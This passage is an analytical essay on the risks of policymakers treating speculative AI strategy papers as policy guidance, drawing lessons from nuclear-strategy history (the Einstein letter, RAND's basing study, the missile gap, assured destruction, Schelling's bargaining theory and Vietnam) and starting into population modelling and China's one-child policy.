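# When Policymakers Treat Speculative AI Strategy as Policy Guidance: Risks, Precedents and Safeguards

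## Speculative AI strategy and the ways research reaches decisions

Speculative strategy analysis is reasoning about how to handle a future technology or threat for which there is little direct evidence. In artificial intelligence (AI), most of it concerns systems that do not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Researchers study both largely because of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. They argue from assumptions, build small mathematical models and write stories about how the coming years might go.

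Governments now write laws and strategies for advanced AI, and some officials read speculative analysis of AI strategy. These officials need policy guidance, meaning advice for action whose author has weighed costs, alternatives, feasibility and legal limits. Speculative analysis rarely offers that. An official reads it literally when they take it as a statement of what will happen or what somebody should do.

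The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) shows how easily an author can invite readers to treat speculative analysis as policy guidance. Near the end, Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In the next sentence, he offers a practical upshot for readers who want one: "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI capability and be ready to slow down before full deployment. The abstract includes this phrase but omits the disclaimer.

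Readers took Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as advice. Jack Clark (2026), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 445*, kept the "if" in the summary but put "so we should go for it" in the heading. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent. Bostrom had asked readers of the forum version not to fixate on the numbers, and had warned that a verdict on the best timeline would have to consider factors the paper leaves out. Interpreting the paper is harder for an official with ten minutes and a one-page brief than for Clark and Häggström, who both know the field well.

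### Four kinds of text

In a conditional argument, the author claims that something follows if certain assumptions hold, without claiming that they do. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that if superintelligence is coming this century, the world will need an unusual capacity to make global decisions quickly and decisively. They say they "will not argue that this is a plausible or probable development", and they invite sceptics to treat the argument as an intellectual exercise.

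One of the paper's desired conditions is that somebody can take drastic steps in time, possibly including intensive worldwide surveillance, if a catastrophic failure of global coordination is otherwise unavoidable. The surveillance would apply only if superintelligence were on the way and coordination were about to fail. A reader who drops both conditions would mistake the paper for a call for global surveillance.

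A model result is what comes out of a set of equations once somebody has chosen the inputs. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. The model weighs two dangers. Write s for the yearly risk of catastrophe from everything other than AI, and r(t) for the risk that launching superintelligence in year t ends in disaster. Humanity gets through both with probability

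e^(−st) × (1 − r(t)),

and this peaks when −r′(t) / (1 − r(t)) = s. In words: keep waiting for as long as another year of safety research raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the year's background danger takes away.

The best time to launch depends heavily on the inputs, as in this example with illustrative numbers (not Binder's). If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and research removes 2 per cent of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to about 5 per cent. If research removes 10 per cent a year, it is when AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. Nobody knows the background risk or how fast research reduces AI risk. Binder calls any such estimate "necessarily very speculative", and an official who quotes "a few per cent" without that caveat is treating an assumption about research productivity as a safety standard.

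A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future. *How I Approach AI Policy*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes one in which drug discovery speeds up late in this decade, the US regulator's backlog hits a record, and a Silicon Valley drug company threatens to move to somewhere like the United Arab Emirates. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 story about a race to superintelligence. Detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 per cent. The author may know this and want the story for another purpose, such as finding out which institution would fail first.

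*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms, according to Bostrom's summary. Yudkowsky and Soares mean this recommendation literally, but officials still have to ask whether they weighed the considerations that policy guidance requires.

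### From analysis to guidance

Before a conditional argument, a model result or a scenario can guide a decision, somebody has to supply what its author left out, most obviously an estimate of how likely the assumptions are to hold. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp write that when nobody questions the speculative assumption that AGI will exist, it "becomes the given assumption" and constrains every other choice, even though AGI could have been treated as one of several outcomes for policy to promote or avoid.

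Probabilities for AGI are personal judgements that researchers collect by polling experts about something without precedent, so a figure can hide ignorance as well as express it. Climate economics has the same difficulty. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the usual methods for appraising a model's uncertainty give only an optimistic lower bound, and that such models are tools for theorists and not for justifying policy. That seems too strong as a general rule, because an official who declines to put a number on a danger must still decide whether to act, and that decision will rest on an implicit number that the official hasn't examined. A range with a note on where it came from is better than a bare point estimate or no estimate at all.

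Costs and alternatives are usually missing too. In Binder's model, the only choice is the launch date. A minister has dozens of options, and all of them have costs. Most, such as reporting duties, liability rules and funding for safety research, are not in the model. No government can directly set the date of superintelligence, and attempts to change it have side effects. Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete proposals to further research, and add that each would have to fit the capacities, resources and political constraints of whoever would carry it out. An option available to the US government may not be available to Kenya's, and both are constrained by their courts.

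Conclusions about AI strategy can also depend on whose interests are counted. Binder found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger gambles with AI than humanity as a whole should. Both answers come from the same equations, with different interests entered into them. Only a political process can decide whose interests count for a country, but a reader who sees only the answer may not notice that it depends on a value judgement.

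### How officials use research

Misreading is one of several things that can happen to a paper in a ministry. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Carol Weiss (1979) drew on years of work with the US government to identify seven meanings of research "use" in policymaking. Most people now cite a shorter list of three broad categories from the wider literature. Alkin and King, in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, trace this list to two traditions, educational testing and social research.

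Most researchers hope for instrumental use, in which an official reads a study and makes a particular decision because of it. In conceptual use, which Weiss called enlightenment, research changes how officials understand a problem without settling any one decision. Symbolic use means citing research to justify a decision already made on other grounds. In a less visible form of symbolic use, officials cite research still under way as a reason not to act yet.

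Weiss thought the conceptual use of research mattered more than people assumed. Conaway's *Research for Policy's Sake*, a short appreciation of an earlier Weiss article from 1977, highlights that article's claim that officials use research less to find solutions than to understand a problem. If that holds for AI, a speculative paper's influence will show up in which dangers a committee thinks to ask about, and will mostly be invisible in the text of any law.

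Telling the three uses apart in a given case takes evidence of the order of events and of what would have happened without the research. *Climbing the Ladder*, a study of 1,129 Canadian social scientists by Landry and colleagues, gives the strict test for instrumental use: knowledge from a single study led users to decisions they would not otherwise have made. The sign of symbolic use is that decision-makers had their stance before the research came in, which the William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* calls political use.

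| Use | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Drafts or minutes show the decision changing after officials read the study; the study's own figures turn up in the final text | An earlier draft already contains the decision |
| Conceptual | New terms and questions spread through hearings and strategies over several years; officials remember where they met them | The same terms were already common from other sources |
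| Symbolic | Officials held the position first, cite only friendly studies, and do not budge when the authors issue a correction | Officials changed or dropped the plan when the research turned against it |

None of this evidence is conclusive on its own. After a correction, a government may keep a policy out of inertia or because it had other good reasons for it all along.

Much of the commentary on AI policy applies looser tests than these. Müller and Spielkamp report that a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, placed a fellow with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's AI forums of 2023 and 2024. Müller and Spielkamp say this demonstrates direct channels of influence. The placement does show that a channel existed, but it would take drafts, minutes or interviews to establish whether any ideas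 reached Heinrich through it and whether they changed what he did.

Clearer caveats (stated limits on a conclusion, such as an assumption or a margin of error) may help officials who misread a paper, but they won't stop officials who understand the caveats and leave them out because they are inconvenient.

### The certainty trough

Caveats can also disappear without anyone intending it. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1990) noticed that the people who produced the figures for missile accuracy knew how they had arrived at them and had doubts. People who relied on the figures without producing them had fewer doubts, and outsiders hostile to the missile programme had the most. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty is lowest at a middle distance from the work.

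Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, was on the far side of the dip. He favoured bombers and argued in his campaign that nobody had tested the missiles rigorously.

The idea is often cited, but the book behind it is a historical study of one technology, and the curve does not plot measured confidence. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) writes only that "several pieces of research suggest" the pattern and describes the figure as schematic. A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), fairly objects that the horizontal axis mixes closeness to the work with political allegiance. Goldwater's doubts, for example, came at least as much from his preference for bombers as from his distance from the work.

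Myanna Lahsen raised a more damaging objection after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. She found that producers and users were hard to tell apart, because several groups had built parts of each model. The modellers were also sometimes worse than some users at spotting a model's flaws, because being close to the work had made them attached to it.

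Both patterns are plausible for AI strategy. An adviser who condenses forty pages into one will tend to drop the assumptions first, which is broadly what one would expect from the trough. But some authors are more certain than nearly all their readers. Bostrom describes Yudkowsky and Soares as regarding the arrival of superintelligent AI as almost certain doom, and few officials who have read them would go that far. The trough is therefore only a reason to check whether a briefing's author is more confident than the paper's, which is easy to do by reading the two side by side. Missile engineers could also test some of their missiles by flying them, but nobody can test a claim about superintelligence that way before one exists.

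### Two ways to be wrong

An official can err by acting on a speculative warning that proves wrong or by ignoring one that proves right. Decision theory has a simple rule for weighing these errors. A measure is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the harm the measure would avert if it is, and C is the cost of the measure. A measure that costs $1 billion and would avert $100 billion of harm is worth taking if the danger is more than 1 per cent likely.

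The rule becomes unreliable when applied to existential risk. Müller and Spielkamp object that if L includes nearly endless future generations, even a 1 per cent chance of affecting them outweighs anything that could happen to people now, and respect for present human rights no longer affects the result. They are right that this could justify almost any measure on almost any evidence. But their objection applies only to including future generations in L. It does not show that p is small, and a danger that could kill most people now alive is serious even if future generations are not counted.

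The opposite mistake is to assume that anything unproven has zero probability. Hyperdimensional describes a planning problem in which existing law can probably cope with today's language models and their better successors, but later systems might force a rethink of nearly every institution, and merely discussing such systems seriously can mark a person as a crank. In 2025 the author guessed that these systems would first appear between 2029 and 2035, with real uncertainty in both directions. At the start of that year, the author had also predicted that models would rank with the best human programmers by some measures, automate a meaningful share of the work inside leading AI laboratories and find new mathematics. By the author's own scoring, all of this happened in some form within the year, so an official who had waited for proof would have acted too late.

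Bostrom suggests that if a government halts AI development too early and nothing seems to come of it, people will be less willing to halt it later, when a halt would help. Ignored warnings also discredit whoever gave them if no disaster follows.

These decisions are hard to judge in hindsight because a sound decision can turn out badly. A warning with a 10 per cent chance of being right will turn out wrong nine times in ten, yet an official who acted on it may have been right to do so. Another official may have reasonably declined to act on a 1 per cent danger, after studying it carefully and finding the only available measure ruinous, even if the danger then occurred.

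## Nuclear strategists and American defence policy, 1939–1968

American officials made their early decisions about nuclear weapons with almost no experience to guide them. They received the first advice before anyone had built a bomb, and there has still been no war in which both sides had one. The advice came first from physicists and later from civilian strategists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force.

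### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Germany when Hitler came to power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept it secret for most of the decade. After German chemists split the uranium atom in late 1938, Szilard feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939.

In the letter to Roosevelt, Szilard wrote that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was almost certain to come soon. He thought it only "conceivable" that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs, which might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. His evidence about Germany was thin. The Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines they had taken over, and a senior official's son worked at the Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments. Szilard asked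 Roosevelt to appoint somebody to keep in touch with the physicists, help them find money and secure a supply of ore.

Roosevelt appointed a committee, and its first grant was $6,000. The programme became large only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. Roosevelt approved a full effort that October.

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, Haydn Belfield suggests that the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year, and Belfield doubts that Congress would have paid that in peacetime. Einstein's letter was not the only cause, since the decision to build the bomb came two years later and followed a British report. But the British scientists also feared a German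 bomb, so Belfield's point still holds if it is about that fear rather than the letter itself.

Szilard was right that an atomic bomb was possible but wrong that Germany was racing to build one. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a large bomb programme. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists he consulted expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers.

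The Allies found this out in November 1944, when an American intelligence team read the papers of German physicists in newly captured Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, heard the news from a British colleague around then and asked to go home. Belfield says Rotblat was the only scientist to resign over it.

Everybody else stayed on the project. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan, so the project already had a second purpose when its original one, countering a German bomb, disappeared. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test followed in July. That month, Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the terms and refused to surrender, but it never reached him. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki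 in August.

Starting the project was sensible when judged by probability, harm and cost. A German monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe, and in 1941 nobody could say it was unlikely. Belfield agrees that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante". But nobody had decided in advance what the project should do if Germany turned out to have no bomb. By the time this was known, the project involved thousands of people, and the war with Japan had become another reason to continue.

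### Where to put the bombers

In the summer of 1951, Air Force headquarters staff asked RAND for advice on choosing overseas bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a logician by training, took on what looked like a dull logistics problem. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) reframed it as a question of whether American bombers would survive long enough to take off.

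The Air Force expected to have about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers by 1956. A B-47 could fly out 1,750 nautical miles and return without refuelling, but the Soviet industrial heartland lay 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force therefore planned to move most of the bombers to about 70 overseas bases at the outbreak of war and fight from there.

Wohlstetter's team compared this plan with three others. The bombers could fight from overseas bases further from the Soviet Union, or they could be based in the United States and refuel either in the air from tankers or at overseas bases used only for refuelling. The team then examined the distances from a base to its targets, to the best points of entry into Soviet air defences, to its supplies, and to the Soviet bombers that might attack it.

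The cost of air refuelling rose steeply with distance to the target. With air refuelling, a B-47 force cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as at its unrefuelled radius, and ten times as much at 5,200. An overseas refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing, excluding the cost of defending the base. In one comparison, a campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets cost 3.2 times as much with tankers as with refuelling on the ground.

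The routes into the Soviet Union also favoured refuelling bases around its edge. Bombers refuelled in the air and flying directly from America would arrive from the north, where the Soviets could concentrate their fighters. Refuelling bases would force the Soviets to spread their fighters out and let bombers come in from the south at night. Supply mattered less, though keeping a wing at a full overseas base in peacetime cost over 50 per cent more than keeping it at home.

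On the distances considered so far, overseas bases looked good, and closer ones looked better. The last distance reversed this for any base where bombers would stay between missions. Five-sixths of the planned overseas operating bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where bombers would have too little warning to escape, and a small number of atomic bombs would destroy most of the force there. Bases in the United States were also vulnerable. An attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers there, but less than 20 per cent if they had adequate warning and took off in time.

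The team then combined these effects to estimate what it would cost to destroy the same targets under each plan. They considered two Soviet attacks on the American bases, one with 200 bombers and 30 atomic bombs and the other with 400 bombers and 120 bombs. Fighting from advanced overseas bases was tolerable under the smaller attack, but under the larger one it cost as much as relying on tankers. The bases further back did worst of all, because they needed expensive refuelling and were still easy to bomb. Refuelling on the ground was cheapest, and its cost hardly changed between the two cases, since a bomber would spend only two or three hours on a base near the enemy and the Soviets could not know which bases were occupied.

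The study deserved its influence because of that last comparison. Wohlstetter and colleagues admitted that they had "no reliable knowledge" of what the Soviets would be able to do in 1956, so they looked for a plan that would work across a range of Soviet capabilities. A separate team also confirmed the findings about home bases, and an Air Staff committee reviewed the analysis in 1953.

It is harder to establish how far the study changed basing. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) records that the team finished the first phase in 1953 and briefed the Air Staff and several commands on it. By April 1954 the Air Force had adopted refuelling bases for some of its medium-bomber wings. Bruce Smith, in *The RAND Corporation* (1966), credits the study with changing Air Force policy. But Wohlstetter and his colleagues noted that the Air Force already meant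 to use its heavy bombers in much the way they recommended, and that a growing nuclear stockpile was already changing the plans. The study most likely sped up a shift that had already begun and extended it to the medium bombers.

Its answer was also short-lived. In February 1954, two months before the full study came out, Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that the defences they were recommending for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The 1956 follow-up proposed about fifty further measures, including shelters for aircraft and faster take-off. RAND estimated that these measures would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence.

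Even careful analysis lost its caveats when it reached a wider audience. Wohlstetter's 1959 article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" argued that deterrence was much harder to maintain than people assumed. General Smith, writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Overseas Bases in Unlimited War*), took the article to belittle overseas bases. Wohlstetter replied in the same magazine (*Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*) that he thought the bases indispensable. He had discussed only one of their functions, as he had stated in the original article.

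### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. On 7 November, a panel of outside experts presented President Eisenhower and the National Security Council with a secret report, known as the Gaither report after the panel's first director, H. Rowan Gaither. The panel was originally asked to compare ways of protecting civilians from nuclear attack, but it gave the highest priority to protecting American bombers.

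The Security Resources Panel's *Report to the President* (1957) warned that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to attack with ICBMs, against which the American bomber force would be "almost completely vulnerable under present programs". The measures the panel ranked highest would cost $19 billion over five years. A further $25 billion would go on fallout shelters and other defences for civilians. The entire annual defence budget was then $38 billion.

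Some of the panel's advice followed the same logic as RAND's: putting bombers on alert, dispersing and sheltering them, and building radar that could detect missiles. These steps made sense for a wide range of possible Soviet forces. The panel also wanted to raise the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, "to match Russia's expected early ICBM capability". This proposal depended on a forecast, yet the panel complained elsewhere in the report that the government had "too few solid facts" about what the Soviets could do. RAND had argued a year earlier that matching the enemy weapon for weapon was irrelevant, because a large force that could not survive an attack would deter nobody.

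Eisenhower did not adopt the whole programme. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode shows that the Council discussed the report again in January 1958 and asked for further reports on missile defence, retaliatory forces and shelters. By then newspapers had reported the story, which gave Eisenhower's critics a new argument.

The forecasts of Soviet missiles came from the intelligence agencies. In December 1957, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they estimated that the Soviets would probably have 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961. The estimate was about the same that November, when John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, won the presidency.

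On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), attributed the low number to a Soviet decision in about 1958 to build only a few of the first ICBMs and wait for a smaller one. The first model worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy in quantity. Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50, but even the estimate of 10 to 25 proved somewhat high.

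Photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellite, did much to settle the matter, but the CIA (1975) also credited secret agents and intercepted communications. In September the analysts believed they had good coverage of just over half the areas where missiles were most likely to be. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day dates the final proof to a satellite mission late in the year.

The analysts went wrong mainly in reasoning about Soviet intentions. They knew that the Soviets had a working missile and thought that a large force would be very valuable to them, so they concluded that the Soviets must be building one. They had found no deployed missiles, but they did not take this as evidence that there were none, because they could not watch most of the country. In April 1960 a working group under an Army officer reported that the only operational site was the test range. This contradicted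 the official estimate, which changed little. British analysts with much the same raw intelligence made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

The people who produced the numbers knew that the evidence for them was weak. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, called the evidence on deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" in a briefing note he drafted in February 1961. He would have preferred to give no figures, but wrote that the threat was so important that "we do not have the option" of leaving them out. Kent was probably right, since defence planners would otherwise have made up their own. But a single figure for a probable force gave planners little idea of how much of it was guesswork.

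The correction did not stop the build-up. Kennedy had expanded the Polaris submarine and Minuteman missile programmes in the spring of 1961, before the new estimate, and the United States later deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Belfield suggests that fear of a gap brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years. That is plausible for the size of the force, but the programme began before the fear arose. Belfield's timeline includes a failed American test in June 1957, two months before the first successful Soviet one, and the Gaither panel proposed enlarging a missile force that the Air Force already planned.

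The danger to Europe was real, however. The same estimate that lowered the count of Soviet ICBMs confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets there.

### Assured destruction

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, needed a way to decide when the country had enough missiles. Some generals wanted thousands. If American missiles were meant to destroy Soviet missiles, every new Soviet launcher would justify more American ones, with no obvious place to stop. McNamara's systems analysts, led by the former RAND economist Alain Enthoven, found a limit by aiming at Soviet cities instead.

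The method was simple. The analysts assumed that the Soviets had struck first, took the American warheads that would survive and get through, and assigned them to Soviet cities. They then calculated how many people would die and how much industry would be lost as the number of warheads rose. Enthoven and Wayne Smith later published the results in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971):

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
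|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% |

The first hundred warheads would kill 37 million people. Between 800 and 1,600, each extra hundred would kill about 2.5 million more but destroy almost no more industry, because the large cities would already be gone. Doubling the force from 400 to 800 warheads would add only one percentage point to the industrial damage, so an economist would stop buying at around 400.

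McNamara told Congress in 1965 that the ability to destroy a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry would deter an attack. He called this "assured destruction". These thresholds are close to the figures for 400 warheads, the point at which additional warheads begin to add much less destruction. By 1968 he had lowered the thresholds to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry.

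The curve flattens where it does because of how the Soviet population was spread among cities, and the calculation took no account of what Soviet leaders feared. If the population had been concentrated in fewer cities, the same method would have produced a different curve and so a different threshold for deterring the same leaders. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that any real political leader would regard the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder. If he was right, the thresholds were far higher than deterrence required.

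The figure was useful in budgeting because it gave McNamara a reason to refuse requests for more missiles. It is less clear that it determined how many he bought. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), David Halberstam describes McNamara defending a request for 950 Minutemen as the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting "murdered". When McNamara lowered the thresholds between 1965 and 1968, the planned force stayed at 1,000. He seems to have reached that number largely by bargaining with the Air Force and Congress, then used the curve to justify it.

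The figure nonetheless became a doctrine. McNamara repeated it in his annual statements to Congress, and in a 1967 speech he called assured destruction the essence of deterrence. Officials and scholars then used the doctrine to argue against missile defences, reasoning that a country that could protect its cities would undermine the other side's deterrent. War plans, meanwhile, still assigned many weapons to military targets. Donald Brennan, a critic of the doctrine, later added "mutual" to "assured destruction" to produce the acronym MAD.

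### Bargaining by bombing

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had spent time at RAND, asked how a country could use force without trying to win outright. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he distinguished taking something by brute force from hurting an enemy until he gives it up. The power to hurt is useful in bargaining only if the enemy expects the pain to continue if he refuses and to stop if he complies. The prospect of further damage persuades him, so an attacker who destroys everything at once has nothing left to threaten.

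Schelling thought it was harder to make an enemy act than to deter him from acting. A government that wants to deter an enemy may only need to give a warning and wait, but to compel him it has to say what it wants and by when, and be able to tell whether he has done it.

From March 1965 until the autumn of 1968, the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. It began with limited attacks, increased them by stages and paused several times to see whether Hanoi would negotiate. This looks like Schelling's theory in practice, and Fred Kaplan reports in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official and a friend of Schelling's, asked Schelling in 1964 for advice on a bombing campaign.

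According to Kaplan, the two men could not think of anything the United States could ask North Vietnam to stop doing that Hanoi would agree to stop, that Washington could verify, and that Hanoi could not simply resume once the bombing ended. Schelling did advise that a campaign that had not worked within three weeks would not work at all, but Rolling Thunder went on for more than three years.

If Kaplan is right, Schelling's theory gave the officials good reason to hesitate, because they could not meet its conditions. They still used its method of gradual pressure with pauses, but without a demand that the enemy was likely to accept. They read a conditional argument literally, even though they could consult Schelling and had heard his doubts.

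The theory may also have mattered less than this story suggests. Walt Rostow, another of Kennedy's advisers, had been urging attacks on the North since 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had drawn up a list of 94 targets and wanted to hit them faster. President Johnson had his own reasons for going slowly, above all his fear that China would enter the war, and some of his advisers hoped mainly to raise morale in South Vietnam. Gradual escalation was the natural compromise between people who wanted more bombing and people who wanted less. In the Pentagon's 1964 Sigma war games, bombing failed to break the North's will, but the campaign went ahead anyway.

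### Did the strategists change decisions?

Bruce Kuklick argues in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that the strategists had much less effect on policy than they and their critics believed. In his account, politicians and officials decided on political grounds, and the intellectuals mostly gave them respectable reasons, or excuses afterwards, which is close to symbolic use.

The Joint Committee on Defense Production took nearly the opposite view from Kuklick on the Gaither report. Introducing its 1976 reprint, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, the committee ranked the report among the few documents that had most influenced modern American strategic thinking. Both claims can be true, because the committee was writing about how people thought and Kuklick is mostly concerned with what governments did.

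Kuklick's account fits Vietnam best. Johnson's advisers wanted to bomb for several reasons that did not come from Schelling, and they went ahead even though Schelling, the best-known theorist of the method, could not say what the bombing should achieve. Kuklick's account also fits much of the missile gap episode. The CIA records that both defenders and critics of the Eisenhower administration publicly used the intelligence estimates to support their comparisons of American and Soviet missiles. Belfield notes that nobody knows how much Kennedy believed in the gap and how much he found it useful against the Republicans.

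The basing study is the strongest case against Kuklick. The Air Force asked the question before it had decided on an answer, checked the analysis, and then moved further in the direction the analysts recommended. The warning of a German bomb also counts against his view, since without that fear it is hard to explain why Britain and the United States began so large a project in the middle of a war.

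Assured destruction falls between the two. The analysts probably did not set the number of missiles, but they gave McNamara an argument for keeping it fixed. Their vocabulary stayed in use after he left office and shaped what later governments thought deterrence required.

The analysis influenced decisions most when it answered a practical question that officials had not yet decided, as with the bases, and least when powerful people had already taken sides. These conditions mattered more than the quality of the analysis. Schelling's doubts about bombing were better founded than the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles, but they had less effect.

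### Belfield's lessons for AI

Belfield wrote for people who worry about AI and might one day believe they are in a race to build it. The essay's second case, after Szilard, is Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND in the late 1950s and later became famous for leaking the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there. He did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect it. In 1961 he learned that the missile gap on which he and his colleagues had based years of work did not exist.

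The essay describes how this might happen again. In its scenario, researchers become convinced that a rival, most likely China, has perhaps a 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI first. They call for a national sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which Belfield put at about $84 billion a year. The rival turns out not to have been racing. A US commission has since proposed a roughly similar programme.

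Belfield draws three lessons. The first is to confirm that a rival is racing before joining a sprint. The second is to be wary of secrecy, because it can hide a mistake from the people who would correct it. The third is that scientists should remember that governments cannot run such projects without them, so scientists can refuse to take part or leave.

Belfield follows Ellsberg in saying that the 1961 estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, and dates it to June. But the sharp cut came in the September estimate, which gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers. The later date slightly weakens the point about secrecy, because Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, made the American lead public only a month later, on 21 October.

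Readers of the essay objected more broadly that Belfield had picked two cases in which people overestimated a rival and had mentioned only in passing that they sometimes underestimate one. American intelligence, for example, expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and did not claim to show which mistake is more common. On that reading, it supports checking whether there is a race but gives no reason to presume that there isn't one.

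Belfield acknowledged in the same discussion that checking was not enough in either case. Good information about Germany arrived in 1944 and about Soviet missiles in 1961, but neither the bomb project nor the missile build-up stopped, and by then both had budgets, staff and other purposes.

The check may also be harder for AI. Analysts could count launch pads in satellite photographs. For AI, Belfield suggests tracking computing power, government spending and leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. These could reveal a large project, but an analyst could count a rival's data centres without knowing what the rival is training in them.

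## Population forecasts and China's one-child policy, 1972–1980

In September 1980 the Chinese government announced that most couples should have only one child. A missile scientist had supplied computer projections in support of the policy. Bacaër (2011), in *A Short History of Mathematical Population Dynamics*, finds it hard to name another example of mathematical modelling with so strong a social effect, but how much the projections changed the decision is disputed. They drew partly on ideas from Europe and America, where a computer model of the whole world had recently attracted wide attention.

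### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) described a computer model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a private group worried about humanity's long-term prospects. The model simulated how five quantities affected one another from 1900 to 2100: population, farm output, industrial output, pollution and the stock of non-renewable resources.

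In the standard run, resources give out by the middle of the twenty-first century, and industry, food and population then fall steeply. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, doubling the initial resources lets industry grow for longer, but pollution then stops growth and causes a collapse a few decades later.

Runs with other assumptions produced a stable world. *The Limits to Growth* therefore made conditional arguments and described them as such. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, it called its figures predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". The runs were meant to show how the system tended to behave, such as whether it would overshoot and collapse or level off, and could not show how many people would be alive in a given year. One of the book's remedies was for people to limit births voluntarily.

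The team presented the book in Washington on 2 March 1972 amid great publicity. Hecox recalls in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that the popular press focused on the predictions of collapse.

### From Twente to Beijing

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a changing system towards a goal by adjusting an input, such as a rocket's thrust. In the 1970s a few European researchers, some of them inspired by the Club of Rome, applied it to populations. In *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, Olsder and Strijbos asked how a country could shrink its population to a chosen size as fast as possible if it could set the number of births. They wrote that they were "not concerned with the social and political problems" of doing so.

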